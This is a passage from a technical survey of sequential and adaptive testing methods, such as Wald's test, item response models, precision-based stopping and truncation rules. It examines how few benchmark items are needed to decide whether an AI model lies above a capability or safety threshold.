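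If the true index is exactly at the 1.33 threshold, the chance of approval approaches 50% as the sample grows. The estimate becomes more precise but is still about equally likely to fall on either side. Measuring more parts only narrows the range of true values for which the decision is doubtful. That range shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many parts. With 32 parts, a typical sample, a process within 0.05 of the threshold gets the wrong decision more than 30% of the time.

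An evaluator who compares a benchmark score with a cut has the same problem. A model with a true success rate of 52% will score below 50% on about three in ten tests of 100 items. Early stopping does not help, because Wald's test is also equally likely to put a model with a true rate of exactly 50% above or below the cut.

Jiang and Yang also checked how many real processes were close to the threshold. They took 880 dimensions of manufactured parts, each measured 32 times, and resampled each set of measurements 5,000 times to see how often the decision changed. For at least half of the dimensions, it practically never did. The decision was seriously unstable for 7.84% of them, changing in more than 20% of the resamples, and for 4.77% it changed in more than 30%. So most dimensions were far from the threshold, as the argument for using fewer items assumes.

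That proportion may not hold for AI models. Jiang and Yang note that manufacturers may deliberately run a process near the threshold to balance quality against cost. A developer that faces expensive safeguards above a capability threshold could have a similar reason to keep a model just below it, which would make close cases common.

Manufacturers can raise the pass mark to protect against lucky samples. With 32 parts, requiring an estimated index of at least 1.62 instead of 1.33 reduces the approval rate for a process whose true index is exactly 1.33 to about 5%. This moves the 50% approval point to a level where a wrong approval does less harm, but it also fails some good processes, since one with a true index of 1.62 is approved only about half the time.

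The indifference gap makes a coin-toss verdict acceptable by definition, so the argument depends largely on whether the evaluator is indifferent within that gap. The risk from a model hardly changes between 49% and 51%, so either verdict may be tolerable on risk alone. But the consequences for the developer can change completely if a policy requires safeguards above 50%. Jiang and Yang describe the same tension in factories, where a contract or regulation often sets the threshold. An institution that insists on treating 49% and 51% differently has no indifference gap, so it cannot count on reaching a decision with few items.

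### Several cuts, rankings and trends

Some policies have several levels, each with its own safeguards, so the evaluator has to place the model between two cutoffs. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies a decision of this kind, in which a developer wants to know whether an update improved a model's accuracy, worsened it or left it within a tolerance. People label the answers one at a time until the evidence is conclusive.

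The three possible verdicts require four one-sided tests. At any true change in accuracy, two of these tests could produce a wrong verdict, so each must reach an evidence threshold of 2/alpha instead of 1/alpha. With alpha at 5%, the threshold rises from 20 to 40. Test length depends on the logarithm of the threshold, which increases by about 23%. The verdict "unchanged" is also hard to reach when the tolerance is small, because the test has to rule out both an improvement and a decline. With a tolerance of 2 points, even an update that changed nothing is only 2 points from each cut.

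With enough cuts, classifying a model amounts to scoring it. Suppose an evaluator puts a cut every 10 percentage points and allows a 10-point gap around each. Near the middle of the scale, a fixed-length test needs at least 268 items to separate neighbouring levels with 5% error rates. The same 268 items give a score to within 6 points, so the evaluator might as well report the score.

Ranking models also requires the extra items needed for precision, because two models above the cut may still differ. In a thousand comparisons among the 50 best models, Arviv and colleagues found that pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the full dataset, while pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed 40% of it or less. The closest comparisons needed fewer items when the test could declare models within 2 points of each other equivalent, but it then no longer ranked those models.

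A score from a sequential test is less accurate than one from a test planned to measure it. After 37 items, an ordinary 95% interval extends about 16 points on either side of the score. The score is also biased, because a lucky run of right answers ends the test while the score is too high. If the first eight answers are right, for example, the test stops with a score of 100%. With the 20-point gap, a model whose true accuracy is 60% scores about 65% on average when the test stops. An evaluator who plots such scores for successive models will exaggerate how far they are from the cut.

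An evaluator who wants to track trends as well as make yes-or-no decisions can use sequential testing to reject weak models and then measure the rest properly, as Arviv and colleagues did with their 60-point cutoff. This saves items only on the rejected models.

### Stopping when the score is precise enough

*Precision-based stopping* ends a test when the uncertainty of the score is small enough, regardless of where the cut lies. *Knowing When to Stop* describes optstop, a software package that Toby Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute built around this rule. Optstop repeatedly calculates a 97% credible interval for the model's average success rate, which is a range that contains the rate with 97% probability, given the data and the prior assumptions. In the validation experiments, testing stopped once the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide. The package also has a fallback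 for intervals that have almost stopped shrinking, and it is more cautious at very low success rates.

Pilditch validated the rule in nine settings, which combined three types of score (right-or-wrong marks, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous values) with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten trials per item. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting and recorded where optstop would have stopped, so the early-stopping score and the full score came from the same answers.

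The rule would have removed between 57.2% and 97.3% of the trials, and 81.1% on average. On a scale of 0 to 100, the early scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and at most 2.2. Continuous scores needed only 54 to 142 trials, because each one carries more information than a right-or-wrong mark. These savings are relative to a plan of ten trials per item, and Pilditch notes that they would be smaller relative to a plan with fewer trials.

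These results support optstop as a way to measure performance. They do not make it an efficient way to decide whether a model is above a cut, as the three right-or-wrong settings illustrate:

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | optstop stops after | Wald's test, 40% against 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hard mathematics problems | about 5% | 318 trials | 9 items |
| GPT-4o, graduate-level science questions | about 50% | 815 trials | 64 items |
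| GPT-4o, general knowledge questions | about 83% | about 460 trials | 12 items |

The figure of 460 follows from the average saving Pilditch reports for the three settings. The figures for Wald's test are expected test lengths, assuming 5% error rates and one trial on each randomly drawn item.

Wald's test would usually classify a model at 83% as above a cut of 50% after about a dozen items. Optstop runs for hundreds of trials on the same model because it still has to determine whether the rate is nearer 80% or 86%. For the model at about 50%, Optstop stops with a precise score, but the interval probably includes the cut, so it doesn't settle whether the model is above it. Wald's test does return a verdict for that model, but only because either verdict is acceptable within the 20-point gap.

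The precision rule does not depend on the cut. It tests longest when the success rate is 50%, because right-or-wrong results vary most there. If the cut were at 5% instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mathematics problems would be the closest of the three to it, yet that is where optstop stopped soonest. Pilditch recommends precision-based rules for describing how well a model performs and distinguishes them from rules for choosing between hypotheses.

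An evaluator could add a cutoff to optstop and stop as soon as the credible interval lies entirely on one side of it, but would need to check the error rate of those verdicts separately. In Pilditch's simulations of right-or-wrong data, nominal 94% intervals contained the true success rate only about 80% of the time, and never did when that rate was exactly 0% or 100%.

The choice between a score and a decision also affects which data to collect. Zhou and colleagues use an AI judge to predict the human label for each prompt. To estimate the change in accuracy precisely, a developer would mostly label prompts on which the judge is unsure. If the judge is 99% confident that only the new version answered a prompt correctly, the developer would rarely label that prompt, and would give its label a large weight when they did, to make up for the others left unlabelled.

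That weighting slows down a decision. If the judge were wrong about the prompt, a single label would pull the estimate far down. To keep its error guarantee, the test has to allow for that possibility at every step by letting each label add only a little evidence, so the evidence builds up slowly even if the judge is never wrong. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the design that minimises the variance of the score needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own design labels each prompt at least in proportion to how far its outcome could fall below the judge's prediction, and it needed the fewest labels in total of any method they tried.

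## Choosing items when only the threshold matters

The tests described so far gave every right answer the same weight. An evaluator with a calibrated item bank can do better, because the item parameters give the probability that a model of any given ability solves each item. The evaluator can use these parameters to weight each answer and pick the items that contribute most to the verdict.

### Weighting answers by difficulty

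Reckase combined Wald's test with item response models by keeping the limits and changing only the chances of success. The low and high points become two abilities, at which an item's chances of success are P₁ and P₂, respectively. A right answer adds ln(P₂/P₁) to the log ratio, and a wrong answer adds ln((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁)), which is negative.

Suppose the cut is at an ability of 0, the low point is −0.5, the high point is 0.5 and every item has a discrimination of 1.5. A model at the high point solves an item of difficulty 0 on 68% of trials, compared with 32% for a model at the low point. A right answer therefore adds 0.75 to the log ratio, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. On an item of difficulty 2, the chances of success are 9.5% at the high point and 2.3% at the low point. A right answer then adds 1.42, but a wrong one subtracts only 0.08, because a model at either point would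 probably fail.

| Item difficulty | Right answer adds | Wrong answer subtracts | Average movement, model at 0.5 | Average movement, model at −0.5 | Failures in a row needed for a "below" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +0.27 | −0.27 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.29 | +0.19 | −0.14 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | 39 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 164 |

For a model at the high point, the item of difficulty 2 provides about a quarter as much evidence on average as the item at the cut. With unlimited items at the cut and 5% error rates, the test stops when right answers outnumber wrong answers by 4, or the reverse. That takes about 10 items on average for a model at the high or low point, and 16 for a model at the cut. If every item had a difficulty of 2, Wald's formula would give an average of about 40 items at the high point and 62 at the low point.

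The last column matters most for tests of rare capabilities. If an evaluator uses only very hard tasks, each success is strong evidence, but a model can fail 20 tasks of difficulty 2 in a row without the test reaching a "below" verdict.

Guessing makes hard items even less informative. If a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question a quarter of the time, a right answer at difficulty 2 adds 0.18 to the log-likelihood ratio instead of 1.42. For a model at the high point, such an item provides on average about a twentieth as much evidence as one at the cut.

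Guessing can also keep the log ratio from changing steadily in one direction as the cut moves, an earlier finding that Nydick (2014) cites in *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test and Binary Item Response Models*. For example, a right answer to the multiple-choice item of difficulty 2 adds 0.01 to the log ratio if the cut is at −2, 0.18 if it is at 0 and 0.44 if it is at 2. The answer is therefore stronger evidence that the model is above a high cut than above a low one. Without guessing, the amount added falls as the cut rises, from 1.50 to 1.42 to 0.75.

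### Fisher information and relative entropy

*Fisher information* measures how much one answer is expected to tell about ability near a single point. For the two-parameter model it is

I(θ) = a² P(θ) (1 − P(θ))

An item's information is highest where the chance of success is one half, and doubling the item's discrimination quadruples its information at that point. In the example, an item of difficulty 0 has information 0.56 at the cut, and an item of difficulty 2 has 0.10.

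*Relative entropy*, also called Kullback-Leibler information, measures how well an item separates two particular abilities:

K = P₂ ln(P₂/P₁) + (1 − P₂) ln((1 − P₂)/(1 − P₁))

An item's relative entropy is the average change in the log likelihood ratio when a model at the high point answers it. This is the divergence from the previous section, calculated for one item. Eggen argues that it suits a classification test better than Fisher information does, because the likelihood ratio determines when the test stops. When the two points are close together, though, relative entropy is about half the Fisher information times the squared distance between the points, so the two measures rank items in nearly the same order. For the item at the cut, this approximation gives 0.28, and the exact value is 0.27.

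### At the cut or at the current estimate

Most adaptive tests pick the item with the most Fisher information at the current ability estimate, which works well for measuring ability. When the test only has to decide whether ability exceeds a threshold, the obvious alternative is to pick the items with the most information at the threshold, whatever the examinee's ability.

The better choice depends on the examinee and on guessing. The table shows how far the log ratio moves on average towards the correct verdict, for examinees two units from the cut. The low point, high point and discrimination are the same as before.

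| Examinee and item type | Item at the cut | Item halfway | Item at the examinee's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 2, no guessing | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Ability 2, 25% guessing | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Ability −2, 25% guessing | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

When examinees can't get items right by guessing, the best items have a difficulty about halfway between the cut and the examinee's ability. An item provides the most evidence when the examinee's chance of success differs most from that of someone at the cut, and if all items have equal discrimination, this happens near the midpoint. Items at the cut and items at the examinee's ability are both less useful, by almost the same amount. When guessing is possible, an able examinee should get items at the cut, because a right answer to a harder item might be luck. A weak examinee should get easier items, because failing them is more surprising.

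Following this logic, Nydick proposed a rule that selects the item expected to move the log ratio furthest, given the current ability estimate, and found that it made tests noticeably shorter than the usual rules with no loss of accuracy. It probably saves only a few items for any one examinee, since the rules differ most for examinees far from the cut, who finish quickly anyway. In the example without guessing, an examinee at ability 2 needs about 4.4 items when they are selected at the cut and about 3.7 when they are selected halfway between the cut and the examinee's ability.

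Selecting items at the cut also lets the evaluator rank them by their information there before testing starts, so every model gets the same items in the same order and only the stopping point differs. Ling and colleagues count differing test paths among the main drawbacks of adaptive testing, because they make models harder to compare and results harder to reproduce. A fixed order mostly avoids this problem and lets the evaluator run a batch of tasks in parallel, but reusing the same few items makes them more likely to leak.

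### Eggen's simulations

Eggen tested the likelihood ratio with item response models on the bank of 250 mathematics items described earlier. Each of 5,000 simulated learners began with three fairly easy items, after which the program picked the most informative item at the current estimate. No test could exceed 25 items. With 5% error rates, the results for a single cut were:

| Distance from the cut to each end of the gap | Average items | Correct verdicts |
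|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 23.2 | 95.8% |
| 0.16 | 15.4 | 95.2% |
| 0.21 | 11.4 | 95.2% |

Doubling the width of the gap halved the length of the test and reduced accuracy by half a percentage point. One sentence in Eggen's text says that wider gaps need more items, but the results show the opposite. The 25-item maximum explains part of this. With the narrowest gap and items of typical discrimination at the cut, even the average learner would need about 31 items, so many tests must have ended at the maximum with a forced verdict. The narrow gap therefore used more items without providing the stricter guarantee it appeared to offer.

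Eggen also compared selection rules, but only in a problem with two cuts, at −0.13 and 0.33. Some rules chose items that best separated a fixed pair of abilities, such as 0 and 0.20 or −0.26 and 0.46. The others chose the best item at the cut nearest to the learner's current score. With 5% error rates, using the nearest cut took 16.8 items, compared with 18.4 to 18.7 for the fixed pairs, and was slightly more accurate. Relative entropy and Fisher information gave almost the same results when used to measure information at that cut.

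### The science-assessment experiment

Balsubramani compared item-selection rules with the theoretical minimum test length, using the published parameters of 268 right-or-wrong items from the 2019 US national science assessment for 13- and 14-year-olds. One test classified simulated students as Proficient or not, with a cut at an ability of 0.46. Another added a cut at −0.32 to classify them as below Basic, Basic, or Proficient and above. The simulated abilities lay on a grid, and those nearest a cut were about a quarter of a unit from it.

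The experiment also included a rule devised by the statistician Herman Chernoff, alongside selection at the nearest cut and at the current estimate. This rule finds the ability that best fits the answers so far, then picks the items that best distinguish it from whichever ability in another level is hardest to tell apart from it. Sometimes the rule needs a mixture of two items, because no single item distinguishes the estimate well from every ability in the other levels.

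For students next to a cut, Chernoff's rule needed 2.6 to 4.0 times the minimum length when the permitted error rate was 10%, and 1.3 to 1.7 times when it was 0.01%. Most of the excess came from the stopping limit. To allow for an error at any of up to 12 rival abilities, the test with two cuts required a log ratio of ln(12/0.1), or 4.8, although in theory a 10% error rate requires only 1.8. At 0.01%, the figures were 11.7 and 9.2, so the allowance added proportionally less.

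The stopping limit also made the tests more accurate than required. Near a cut, they made at most a fifth of the permitted errors, so Balsubramani also calculated the minimum length for the error rates each test achieved. With one cut, tests using Chernoff's rule were 8% to 15% longer than this minimum, and tests using selection at the cut were about 2% to 6% longer. The most informative item at the cut was also the best one for separating the abilities on either side. Selection at the cut used it from the start, while Chernoff's rule chose some items using early, wrong estimates of ability.

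With two cuts, selection at the nearest cut did much worse for students between the cuts. For example, the test of a Basic student at an ability of 0.21, just below the Proficient cut, has to show that the student is neither Proficient nor below Basic. The best item at the Proficient cut provided only 0.08 of evidence per answer against the below-Basic alternative, compared with 0.18 for the best mixture of two items. Selection at the nearest cut still used that one item for 60% to 71% of answers. It needed 70% to 74% more items than the minimum, compared with 25% to 31% more for Chernoff's rule and 36% to 45% more for selection at the current estimate. Depending on the error rate, it used 6 to 26 more items than Chernoff's rule.

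The choice of selection rule mattered little across the whole student population. With one cut, Chernoff's rule needed 18.3 items on average, and selection at the cut needed 0.7 fewer. With two cuts, Chernoff's rule needed 45.2, and selection at the cut needed about the same number. An evaluator with a single threshold so has little reason to use anything more complicated than selection at the cut, but an evaluator with several thresholds should check the middle levels separately.

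In these comparisons, a test could repeat an item, and each answer counted as new evidence about ability. With one cut, selecting items at the cut gave the same item repeatedly. An AI model that happens to know the answer may get it right every time, whatever its general ability, so an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond one item has to use many.

The bank then runs short because, near the cuts, only 6 to 27 of its 268 items had at least half the information of the best one. Random selection would have needed 4 to 6 times as many answers as the best selection. With each item used only once and a permitted error rate of 1%, Balsubramani used up the whole bank in 12% to 34% of tests near a cut. The forced verdicts in those tests were right 90% to 97% of the time. At two of the abilities, these tests pushed the overall error rate above 3%.

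### Item banks for AI models

Researchers have calibrated item banks for AI models using responses from people, other models and earlier runs of the same agent. People can supply far more data. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* used 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese medical examination, calibrated on more than 40,000 fourth- and fifth-year students. The average student is near 0 on the scale.

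The questions suit a cut at the level of the average student because their difficulties have a mean of −0.01 and a standard deviation of only 0.20. If the low and high points are half a unit either side of 0, a 5% test would need about 22 questions of typical discrimination. But the best of the 38 models in the study had abilities of 2.0 to 2.25, and the hardest question has a difficulty of only 1.44. For a cut at 2, Wald's formula gives about 44 typical questions at the low point and 57 at the high point.

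The study's adaptive tests show the same effect. Each test ran until the ability estimate reached a set precision. That took 23 questions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had an ability of 0.25, and 73 for OpenAI's o1, which had an ability of 2.25. A bank of 2,815 questions is large enough for that increase, but a bank of 100 agent tasks might not be, and a threshold meant to separate today's leading models would be at an even higher ability.

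Safety benchmarks have a similar shortage at the top. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calibrated six benchmarks on the responses of 29 to 82 models, counting a safe response as a success. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time.

Suppose a policy sets the cut for that benchmark at 99% safe responses. A model at the cut then gives unsafe responses to 1% of items on average, so it can have at least a 50% chance of failing on no more than 2% of them. Any more such items would push the average above 1% on their own. At most 20 of the 1,000 dialogues can therefore be as difficult as the cut or harder. For HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the maximum is 8. Twenty well-chosen items could be enough to classify a model far from the cut, but in the earlier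 example, classifying a model at the cut took 16 on average and would often take more. For dangerous capabilities, the same limit applies to easy tasks instead of difficult ones. If the cut is a 5% success rate, at most 10% of the tasks can be as easy as the cut or easier.

Benchmarks with a wider spread of scores have a different weakness, which is that only a few of their items distinguish well between models. No model scored above 95% on AIR-Bench 2024, a set of 5,694 risky prompts, but most of its items did little to separate safer models from less safe ones. Spagliardi and colleagues found that six adaptively chosen items were enough to rank ten unseen models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Random selection caught up at about 50 items, because by then the adaptive test had used up the most discriminating ones. Ranking a varied group of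 models is also easier than classifying one model near a threshold, so the six-item result is weak evidence of how long a threshold test would need to be.

Selecting items by information favours those whose discrimination is overestimated. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, calibrated eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of that discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. When an item's discrimination is overestimated, the likelihood ratio gives its answers too much weight, so errors can exceed the stated rates.

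Calibration on existing models is also limited when the threshold is beyond what any of them can do. If every model fails an item, the evaluator learns only that the item is hard, and an unrestricted estimate of its difficulty goes to infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items with no variation between models, which is sensible for comparing those models. But in a test for a new dangerous capability, the tasks that no model has solved may be the ones closest to the threshold. An evaluator could calibrate them on human experts, as the medical examiners did on students, but would then have to assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for models.

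As of December 2026, no published study appears to apply a classification test with a calibrated bank to language models. Existing adaptive tests use other stopping rules. The tests in the medical study and *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) stop when the ability estimate is precise enough. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) calibrates question difficulty from an agent's past runs and stops after a fixed number of questions. Ling and colleagues' survey of the field describes adaptive tests that turn the final ability estimate into a score or a ranking.

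A first trial would need no new model runs. All 38 models in the medical study answered the full bank of 2,815 questions, so its researchers could choose a threshold, replay the answers under each selection rule, and compare the early classifications with those from the full bank.

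## Other stopping rules and a limit on test length

Better items shorten a sequential test on average but do not cap its length. Wald's test can run to several times its average length for a model near the cut, so an evaluator with a limited item pool or budget needs a rule for tests that are still undecided when the items or budget run out.

### What a maximum length does to the error rates

*Truncation* means ending a sequential test at a maximum length and forcing a verdict. The usual rule is to choose the verdict whose Wald limit is nearer to the likelihood ratio on the log scale. When alpha and beta are equal and the gap is centred on 50%, this rule classifies the model as "above" if it has more right answers than wrong ones.

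Truncation raises the error rates because some verdicts are based on weaker evidence than Wald's limits require. Suppose the gap runs from 40% to 60% and the maximum is 65 items. A model at 60% reaches the maximum in 12% of tests, and in nearly a quarter of those it has more wrong answers than right. The table gives exact figures for several maximum lengths, with Wald's limits set for 5% errors.

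| Maximum length | Error rate at either end of the gap | Average items, model at 60% | Average items, model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 9.9% | 29 | 34 |
| 65 | 6.1% | 34 | 45 |
| 101 | 4.3% | 36 | 55 |
| None | 3.8% | 37 | 64 |

A fixed-length test with a 5% error rate takes 65 items here. Limiting the sequential test to a maximum well above 65 items has little effect on its error rate, but a maximum well below 65 raises the error rate to roughly twice the permitted level.

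In *Modern Sequential Analysis and its Applications to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Bartroff, Finkelman and Lai (2011) simulated tests with a pool of 1,136 real multiple-choice items, a cut at an ability of −1.32 and a gap of a quarter of a unit on either side. With Wald's limits for 5% errors and a maximum of 50 items, 16.1% of examinees at the high point received a false "below" verdict. Setting the limits for 0.1% errors did not lower this rate. Practically every test then ran to 50 items, and the forced verdict was wrong for 16.5% of these examinees.

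The evaluator can shift the cutoff for the forced verdict to reduce one type of error, but the other type then increases. When Bartroff and colleagues required stronger evidence for "below" at the 50th item, false "below" verdicts at the high point fell to 5%, but false "above" verdicts at the low point rose from 16.7% to 39.7%. Fifty of these items are too few to separate the two abilities with 5% error rates on both sides. A fixed 50-item test can achieve those rates only if the low point moves from −1.57 to −1.95, which widens the gap from 0.50 to 0.88. So once the evaluator has fixed the maximum length and both error rates, they can't choose the gap freely.

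### "Undecided" as a third verdict

The evaluator can instead report "undecided" when the items run out. Every "above" or "below" verdict then still comes from one of Wald's limits, so the maximum cannot raise either error rate. With a maximum of 65 items, a model at 60% would get these verdicts:

| Rule at the 65th item | "Above" (right) | "Below" (wrong) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict | 93.9% | 6.1% | none |
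| "Undecided" allowed | 84.4% | 3.3% | 12.3% |

Forcing a verdict in the 12.3% of tests that end undecided classifies the model correctly in 9.5% of all tests and incorrectly in 2.8%. Most undecided tests involve models near the cutoff. A model at 50% is undecided in 36% of tests, compared with 0.3% for a model at 70%.

Whether this helps depends on what happens to an undecided model. A licensing board has to pass or fail every candidate, but an evaluator of AI models can often find more items. Wald's guarantee still holds if the likelihood ratio continues from its last value. Under some policies, however, an evaluator might classify every undecided model as "above", for example because the capability is dangerous. The test then has only two outcomes again, and it flags 15.6% of models at 40%, compared with 6.1% under the usual forced verdict.

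### Stopping when the interval excludes the cut

G. Gage Kingsbury and David Weiss proposed a stopping rule that uses an interval around the examinee's estimated ability. After each answer, the computer updates the estimate and its interval. If the whole interval lies on one side of the cut, the computer stops the test and classifies the examinee on that side. Otherwise, it gives the item most informative at the current estimate.

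The US nursing licence examination applies this rule with a 95% interval, a minimum of 85 items and a maximum of 150, according to the *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) from the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. A candidate whose result is still undecided after 150 items passes if the final ability estimate is at or above the passing standard.

Kingsbury and Weiss (1980), in *A Comparison of Adaptive, Sequential, and Conventional Testing Strategies for Mastery Decisions*, compared the interval rule with the SPRT in simulations, and they returned to the comparison in a 1983 book chapter. The SPRT produced shorter tests on average. The interval rule gave more correct verdicts and balanced the two kinds of error more evenly, and they judged it the better compromise. But a longer test would usually be more accurate under either rule, and their SPRT followed Ferguson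 in treating all items alike.

*Termination Criteria for Computerized Classification Testing* (Thompson, 2011) made a fairer comparison. Both rules used the item parameters, and Thompson adjusted the SPRT's gap until the SPRT was as accurate as the interval rule. At 95.7% correct verdicts, the interval rule needed 52 items on average and the SPRT needed 39.

The interval rule also has a higher error rate than its name suggests. It checks after every answer and stops at the first clear result, so the chance of an error grows with each check, as it does when an evaluator repeats an ordinary test. Setting a minimum test length reduces the error rate, because the estimate changes most during the first few items.

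*Sequential interval estimation* fixes this by changing the stopping rule. In Chang's version, described in *Application of Sequential Interval Estimation to Adaptive Mastery Testing*, testing continues until the items have supplied a set amount of information, regardless of the estimate. The evaluator compares the interval with the cut only after testing stops. A lucky streak can still raise the estimate, but it no longer determines when the test stops.

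The information required is

((z_α + z_β) / ψ)²

where ψ (psi) is the width of the gap, and z_α is the number of standard errors that leaves a probability of alpha in one tail. For 5% error rates, both z values are 1.645. A gap half a unit wide therefore requires an information of (3.29/0.5)², or 43. When the test stops, the evaluator subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate and declares "above" if the result is at or over the cut.

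Chang simulated 1,000 tests at each of several abilities, with the cut at 0 and the gap from 0 to 0.5. The rule passed 3.7% of examinees at the cut and 94.1% of those at 0.6. The guarantee is approximate because the proof covers the limit in which the gap shrinks and the tests become long. The tests averaged about 47 items at every ability, even for examinees far from the cut, because the rule ends a test only when the ability estimate is precise enough.

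Chang also describes a version with two one-sided intervals, which returns no decision when the cut lies between their limits. With the same 47 items, examinees at the cut were undecided 93.6% of the time, and those at 0.3 were undecided 56.8% of the time. The gap is then twice as wide, from −0.5 to 0.5, and restoring its original width takes about four times as many items. Chang presents this as the trade-off for a gap that is symmetric around the cut. But an evaluator can centre the simpler version's gap without adding items, by comparing its interval with a point half a gap below the cut. The additional items provide a stronger guarantee, because with "no decision" available as a third verdict, the error limits hold right up to the cut instead of only outside the gap.

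A third version stops the test when the estimate is 3.29 standard errors from the cut, so estimates farther from the cut need less precision. This is close to the original interval rule with a much wider interval, and it again finishes quickly for clear cases. Average length was 28 items at an ability of 1, 58 at 0.4 and 135 at 0.2, with almost no wrong verdicts. Setting a maximum length mainly left more examinees undecided. At an ability of 0.4, 43% were undecided with a maximum of 40 items and 21% with a maximum of 60, and none received a false "below" verdict.

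### The generalized likelihood ratio

Wald's ratio compares only the abilities at the two ends of the gap, even when an ability far outside the gap fits the answers better. The *generalized likelihood ratio* instead compares the best-fitting ability above the gap with the best-fitting ability below it.

Suppose the gap runs from 40% to 60% and a model gets 8 of its first 10 items right. Wald's ratio is 1.5⁶, or 11.4, which is below the limit of 19, so his test continues. The generalized test compares the best-fitting rate above the gap, 80%, with the best-fitting rate below it, 40%. The answers are 28 times as probable at 80% as at 40%, so this test stops. If a model gets every item right, the generalized test stops after 4 items and Wald's after 8. If 55% of the answers are right, the best-fitting rates outside the gap are its two ends, so the generalized ratio equals Wald's. The generalized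 test therefore saves the most items on models far from the cut.

Wald's limits do not control the errors of this test, because the evaluator picks the comparison after seeing the answers. A model at 40% gets its first four items right in 2.6% of tests, and those tests would all end in a false "above" verdict. Over the whole test, the false "above" rate at 40% is about 7%, compared with 3.8% for the SPRT with the same limits.

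Thompson nevertheless used Wald's limits for both tests and found almost no loss of accuracy. Each simulated test used between 20 and 200 items, and the minimum prevented it from stopping on a short early streak.

| Stopping rule | Distance from the cut to each end of the gap | Average items | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | none | 50 | 93.5% |
| 95% interval | none | 52 | 95.7% |
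| SPRT | 0.3 | 39 | 95.7% |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | 0.3 | 38 | 95.7% |
| SPRT | 0.2 | 56 | 96.2% |
| Generalized likelihood ratio | 0.2 | 48 | 96.1% |

The generalized ratio shortened the test by two items with the wider gap and by seven with the narrower one. The best-fitting ability lies inside a wider gap more often, and when it does, the two tests are the same.

Stricter error rates added little accuracy in these simulations. In a second set, with the narrower gap, Thompson raised the nominal accuracy from 95% to 99%. The SPRT's average length rose from 63 items to 86, but its accuracy stayed at 95.7%. Thompson leaves this mismatch for further research, but the gap explains much of it. About 14% of the simulated candidates had abilities inside the gap, where neither error limit applies. If a quarter of the verdicts on them were wrong, that alone would limit overall accuracy to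 96.5%. The maximum length accounts for some of the remaining errors.

Bartroff and colleagues replaced Wald's limits with limits found by simulation, so that the test meets its error rates despite the maximum length. Their method has three steps:

- Find the gap that the maximum length can support. With 50 items and 5% errors, it ran from −1.95 to −1.07.
- Set strict limits for stopping early, which use up half of each permitted error rate. From the fifth item on, the test declares "below" if the estimate is about 2.7 standard errors under the high point, and "above" if it is about 2.6 over the low point.
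- Set the limit for the last item so that it uses the other half of the permitted false "below" rate. A "below" verdict there requires about 1.67 standard errors.

A test with a single look would require 1.64 standard errors, so the early looks hardly weaken the final one. The table compares the test with early looks to the fixed test and to the SPRT, whose forced verdict has been adjusted. All three wrongly classify 5% of examinees at the high point as "below".

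| Ability | Fixed test: items | Fixed test: "below" | SPRT: items | SPRT: "below" | Generalized: items | Generalized: "below" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 50 | under 0.1% | 27.6 | under 0.1% | 12.6 | 0.1% |
| −1.07 (high point) | 50 | 5.0% | 44.2 | 5.0% | 24.5 | 5.0% |
| −1.32 (cut) | 50 | 25.5% | 46.6 | 24.0% | 32.4 | 25.1% |
| −1.57 | 50 | 62.9% | 42.3 | 60.3% | 34.7 | 59.4% |
| −1.95 | 50 | 95.0% | 29.3 | 93.5% | 23.6 | 92.2% |

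The generalized test is shorter at every ability but gives a few more false "above" verdicts: 7.8% at −1.95, compared with 5.0% for the fixed test. However, the SPRT was at a disadvantage because it had to separate −1.57 from −1.07, while the generalized test used the wider gap. At 5% error rates, an SPRT usually needs 50% to 60% as many items as a fixed test for the same gap. Over the wider gap, it would need about 25 to 30 items at the high point, close to the generalized test's 24.5. Most of the saving there probably comes from choosing a gap wide enough for a 50-item test. This is consistent with Thompson's result, in which the generalized ratio saved only a few items when both tests had the same gap.

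A testing agency cannot always give the best item, so Bartroff and colleagues repeated the simulation, giving each item to at most a quarter of examinees and fixing the mix of three content areas. At the high point, the generalized test then averaged 29.8 items and the SPRT 47.5. They also proved that, when the permitted error rates are very small, no test with the same maximum length, error rates and item selection is appreciably shorter on average than the generalized test at any ability. The proof covers tests that select items adaptively and use each one only once.

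### Curtailment

Another rule, *certain curtailment*, stops a test as soon as the remaining items cannot change the verdict. In the fixed test of 65 items with a pass mark of 33, a model has passed once it has 33 right answers and failed once it has 33 wrong ones. On average, the test stops after about 60 items if the model's true rate of right answers is 50%, about 55 if it is 60%, and about 41 if it is 80%. Stopping early does not reduce accuracy, because the verdict is always the one the full test would have given.

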